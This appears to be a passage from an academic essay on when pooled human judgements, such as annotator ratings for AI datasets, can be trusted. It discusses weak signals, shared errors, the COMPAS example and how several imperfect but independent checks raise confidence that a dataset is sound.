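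The rule gives sensible results in several earlier cases. Under it, an analyst could use a panel of overconfident experts whose errors differ, although most of them would fail a test individually. The rule would have counted against the thumbs-up ratings, because OpenAI had reason to suspect that users reward agreement. Three other cases show weaknesses in its wording.

The first is a very weak signal, because the effect of a shared error depends on its size relative to the signal. If voters are independently right 51% of the time, a majority vote among about 6,800 of them will be right 95% of the time. If a shared error lowers each voter's accuracy by two percentage points, to 49%, the same vote will be right only 5% of the time. Losing two points would hardly matter if voters started at 60%.

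Independent errors can also distort a result, as when random mistakes inflate a survey's estimate of a rare opinion. Such a survey would seem to meet the requirement, because its answers carry a signal and share no error, but its estimate could be badly wrong.

Finally, the inputs may contain no error. Three annotators with firm preferences can still produce a majority cycle, which a single scale of rewards cannot represent.

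A better version of the requirement would be that, before relying on a pooled result for some purpose, one needs grounds to think that the inputs carry a signal about the construct and that the error remaining after pooling is too small to make the result unfit for that purpose. This error includes shared errors, the distortion of percentages, and faults in the pooling method. The requirement applies only when the result is supposed to measure something, so it does not cover votes that bind by authority.

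"Grounds" must be defined carefully, or a developer could meet the requirement with almost any statistic. Evidence provides grounds only if it would probably have looked different had the inputs been bad. High agreement between annotators therefore provides no grounds for ruling out a shared misreading, but good results on items with known answers can provide them.

If we accept this version, the strong claim that every input must be valid adds little for conclusions about a group, and it would exclude some useful judgements. It adds more for conclusions about individuals, as with a personal reward model, because other people's errors cannot cancel out one annotator's. It also adds more when a researcher wants to report how many people have no opinion.

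A defender of the strong claim might answer that a dataset's makers cannot foresee how other people will reuse it, and that valid judgements are safer to reuse. This is partly right, since a record of which annotators gave stable answers would help many later users. But Wallach and colleagues require validity to be reassessed in every new context, so checks by the original makers could reduce the later work without eliminating it. For example, a valid measure of what American annotators find harmful would still need checking before a developer used it in Malaysia.

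### Who checks the checks?

Every check relies on something that could itself be wrong. A developer may test annotators with gold-standard items, but the answer key also comes from human judgement. If several researchers agreed on it by majority vote, the key is a pooled result too. Under a strict procedural reading, someone would first have to establish that the researchers' judgements were valid, which would require another check, and so on, so nobody could ever begin aggregating.

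Stopping early is also risky. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a system that scores how likely defendants in the United States are to reoffend. Its makers define reoffending as a new arrest within two years, although the police sometimes arrest innocent people and many crimes lead to no arrest. COMPAS scores would probably correlate well with those of other systems that also rely on arrests. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement gives a false sense of security, because the systems share a questionable assumption. Similarly, Thomas and colleagues point out that if two evaluations conflict and nobody has tested either, the conflict doesn't show which is wrong.

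The weaker requirement avoids an endless regress because it asks for grounds instead of proof, and imperfect checks can provide grounds. Suppose a developer thinks that a dataset has a 50% chance of being good enough. A check passes 90% of good datasets but also 30% of bad ones. If the dataset passes, the chance that it is good rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

A second check with the same error rates, but independent of the first, would raise the chance to 90%, and a third would raise it to 96%, so none of the three needs to be perfect. But if the later checks pass every bad dataset that the first one passed, as another arrest-based score might, the chance stays at about 75% however many the developer adds.

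The developer also has to know how often a check passes bad datasets. That figure needs support too, but a rough one will often do. If each check passes 50% of bad datasets instead of 30%, three independent passes still raise the chance that the dataset is good from 50% to 85%. Each pass raises that chance as long as the check passes good datasets more often than bad ones.

Independent checks are harder to find than accurate ones. Consistency tests for annotators, for example, can all miss the same misreading of "helpful". Interviewing annotators about what they think the word means would be a better second check than another consistency test, even if the interviewer sometimes misunderstood their replies.

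How many checks are enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open the minimum resources a developer should devote to checks, and one minimum is unlikely to suit every use. A 75% chance that the ratings are sound may be enough for choosing a chatbot's tone, but not for deciding what it tells people about medication doses.
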